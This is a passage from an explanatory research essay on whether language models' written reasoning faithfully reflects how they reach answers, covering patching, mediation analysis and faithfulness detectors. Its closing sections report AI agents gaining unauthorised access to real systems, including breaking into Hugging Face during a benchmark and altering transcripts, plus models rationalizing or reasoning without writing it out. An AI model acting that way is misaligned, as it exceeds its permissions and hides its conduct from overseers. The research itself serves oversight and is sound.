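| No | No | Claude says it carried a 1 when adding 36 and 59 | Tests of both the step and the content, plus a search for the real cause |

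Text-editing tests and patches at the written words mainly address the first column. Causal Faithfulness and probes don't directly address either column.

Besides rationalizations, the last row includes misreports, such as Claude's claim that it carried the 1, and would also include irrelevant filler. Only a test of the suspected cause, such as the expert's line or an early commitment to B, can show that the model was justifying an answer it had already settled on.

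The first row also includes a case many people would call rationalization. The model may invent the 20 °C because the expert recommended indium, and then use that figure to choose B. The stated reason helped produce the answer, so the first premise counts this as reasoning. To find the expert's influence, the experimenter has to trace "20" as well as the answer.

### Putting the claim in causal terms

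The second premise also needs qualification, because a trace shows dependence only under particular changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state their claims in the language of causal inference. That means specifying three things, shown here for the claim that the model used indium's melting point:

- **The estimand** is the exact quantity that would answer the question. Here it could be the change in $z_B-z_A$ on this prompt when the state at "20" takes its value from a run whose text gives 157, with the expert's line unchanged.
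- **The intervention class** is the set of changes the experimenter allows, such as replacing the whole state at that position in any one layer.
- **The equivalence class** is the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart. The model might compare the two melting points, or it might react to some other difference between the runs.

A patch that replaces a whole state may give the same result for an ordinary step and a coded one, while a paraphrase distinguishes them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

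Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal questions, which concern association, intervention and counterfactuals. A probe establishes an association, and a patch establishes the average effect of an intervention over a set of prompts. Whether one particular answer would have been different is a counterfactual question, which needs stronger evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn against mistaking a sufficient component for a necessary one.

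In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supports. For example, papers described patching results with words like "encodes" or "the circuit". They attribute this mismatch to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings. The count also depends on how the annotators interpreted such wording.

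Their warning about counterfactuals applies less strongly to a single explanation than to a general claim about a model. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one state replaced and see whether the answer changes. The hard parts are choosing the replacement, deciding what to hold fixed and interpreting the result. Applying that result to other prompts requires more evidence.

### Is an explanation unfaithful if it omits a hint?

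In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue against treating a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks. They recommend causal methods such as activation patching, while keeping chains of thought for communication. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret models. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

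Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be sound, causally relevant and reasonably complete. A statement is causally relevant if replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. This rules out the case in the third row of the table, where a true account plays no part in producing the answer. Requiring soundness conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness has nothing to do with correctness. If a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 and actually uses 54, its explanation would fail Barez and colleagues' definition even though it reports the computation accurately. Tracing can test whether a statement is causally relevant, but not whether the reasoning is sound.

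Causal evidence is also easy to overstate. Barez and colleagues write that attribution analysis of a trigonometry problem with the hinted answer 4 showed that the intermediate steps had little effect on the answer. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues published for such a problem showed that the hint had produced the intermediate value 0.8, but it did not show whether Claude then used that value.

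In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a hint from a Stanford professor, a hint in metadata, or black squares marking an option. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention it. The researchers then ran other tests on these explanations.

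One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black squares. The text mattered in those cases, but the test doesn't show whether its stated content did.

They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, it came close to 90% at $k=16$. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign of incompleteness rather than occasional faithfulness. But the chance of at least one mention can't fall as $k$ grows. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 responses would be

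$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}=0.89.$$

A model that rarely mentions the hint could therefore still produce the high figure. A mention in one response also does not make the other 15 faithful.

Their mediation analysis is more informative. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer for prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$, both without the hint. Let $x_h$ be the prompt with the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning the model writes for it. They estimate

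$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

These experiments swap the text and don't patch internal states. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on two datasets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two.

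However, a rationalization could also produce an indirect effect. A persuasive argument for B may sway a model that hasn't seen the hint, even if the model that wrote it would have answered B anyway. These invented probabilities of B show how:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the hint** | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| **Prompt with the hint** | 0.90 | 0.95 |

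The direct and indirect effects are both 0.80. But with the hint in place, replacing the reasoning lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, so the answer hardly depended on the reasoning. The experimenter should also report $p(x_h,c_h)-p(x_h,c)$ to test for this dependence in the original run.

In another experiment with Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning written with this hint made the hinted answer less likely. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hint influenced the answer through the reasoning.

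Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide which explanations mentioned the hint, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

They are right that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove rationalization. Their evidence also shows that the text could influence the answer, but not that the original answers needed it. They reject only the inference from an unmentioned hint to rationalization and don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, so their results are compatible with Barez and colleagues' call for causal checks.

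### Validation against known reasons

To learn how often a test is right, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. *SIFT* (2026), which proposes a detector of unfaithful reasoning, notes that nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers have to build cases in which they know the cause or rely on expert labels.

Liu and colleagues built such cases. Besides the two models described above, they trained one to write reasoning although every prompt already contained the correct answer. They treated this reasoning as post-hoc by design. To detect it, they compared the probability of the answer with the reasoning, $p_{\text{orig}}$, and after removing it, $p_{\text{nec}}$:

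$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{\ln p_{\text{orig}}-\ln p_{\text{nec}}}{-\left(\ln p_{\text{orig}}+\ln p_{\text{nec}}\right)}.$$

A score near 0 means that the model didn't need the reasoning. As training progressed, the post-hoc model's score moved in the expected direction. Two other measures, based on paraphrasing the reasoning or replacing it with irrelevant text, largely identified the coded and the irrelevant reasoning as intended.

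A model that has seen the answer in the prompt can still copy it from the end of its reasoning, so the training doesn't guarantee that the reasoning had no effect on the model's final answer. The test removes the reasoning but leaves the answer in the prompt, so any model that can copy the answer from the prompt should get a low score.

The formula can also give a small fall in probability almost the same score as a large one. A fall from 99% to 90% scores 0.83, and a fall from 90% to 20% scores 0.88. Liu and colleagues report effect sizes but no hit rates or false-alarm rates, and they tested changes to the text rather than patching.

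Studies that use labelled chains of thought report error rates. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translated internal states into words and trained a classifier on how these changed across layers and during the reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of faithful and unfaithful chains that a method classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, their method averaged 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1. A text-editing test that cuts the reasoning short scored between 0.505 and 0.722 for Qwen3, depending on the dataset. They didn't compare their method with a patching method.

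A method that catches 75% of unfaithful chains of thought and wrongly flags 25% of faithful ones would raise many false alarms. If 200 of 1,000 chains are unfaithful, it would flag 150 of them along with 200 of the 800 faithful ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

The labels can be wrong or confusing. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared faithfulness measures with human labels and found that the meanings of the label codes in the benchmark's documentation did not match those in its data. Its main finding, stated in the subtitle, is that metric-based detection "fails where models are wrong", and wrong answers are often the ones an investigator wants explained.

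The lookup test with invented names comes closest to validating patching. Its controls suggest that patching can detect a real dependence, but they don't show how often it detects a rationalization. None of the studies behind the lookup test, Causal Faithfulness and the CoT Mediation Index reports hit rates and false-alarm rates on models with a known hidden reason.

A suitable test would use one set of models that follow an expert's recommendation and invent reasons for it, and another set that answer from their written reasons. The researchers would first confirm that the models behave this way by combining each prompt with each text, as in the table of invented probabilities. They would then ask experimenters who don't know which set each model belongs to to classify the models, and count how many in each set are labeled rationalizers. Models trained to rationalize might still be easier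 to detect than models that rationalize without such training.

Some work on planted behaviour comes close to this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison can reveal what the fine-tuning changed, but not whether a particular explanation is true, and it requires the earlier version of the model.

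### Who can run the tests

Patching requires access to a model's internal states. Anyone with enough computing power can patch a model whose weights are public, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can patch a closed one. Text-editing tests require less access, but the experimenter must still be able to insert altered reasoning and have the model continue from it.

Most of the patching evidence on explanations comes from open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Developers generally don't disclose the size of their leading closed models, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much larger they are. Size matters because a larger model may do internally what a smaller one has to write out, which would make it more likely to bypass its written reasoning.

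Developers now have practical reasons to investigate why their models act as they do. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment problems behind these incidents and one other. Confirming this diagnosis would require showing that the model's goal had shaped its stated reasons, as the expert's recommendation may have shaped the melting point.

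Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models' mechanisms fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a shift towards research that can help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on finding misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research. Lindsey says that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context drove its decision. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

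Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would fail elsewhere. A patch that explains one incident must meet the same condition before it can support a wider conclusion.

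Outside investigators may have no access to a model's internal states. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days on site. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore couldn't change an internal state, or even a sentence of the reasoning, and rerun a decision.
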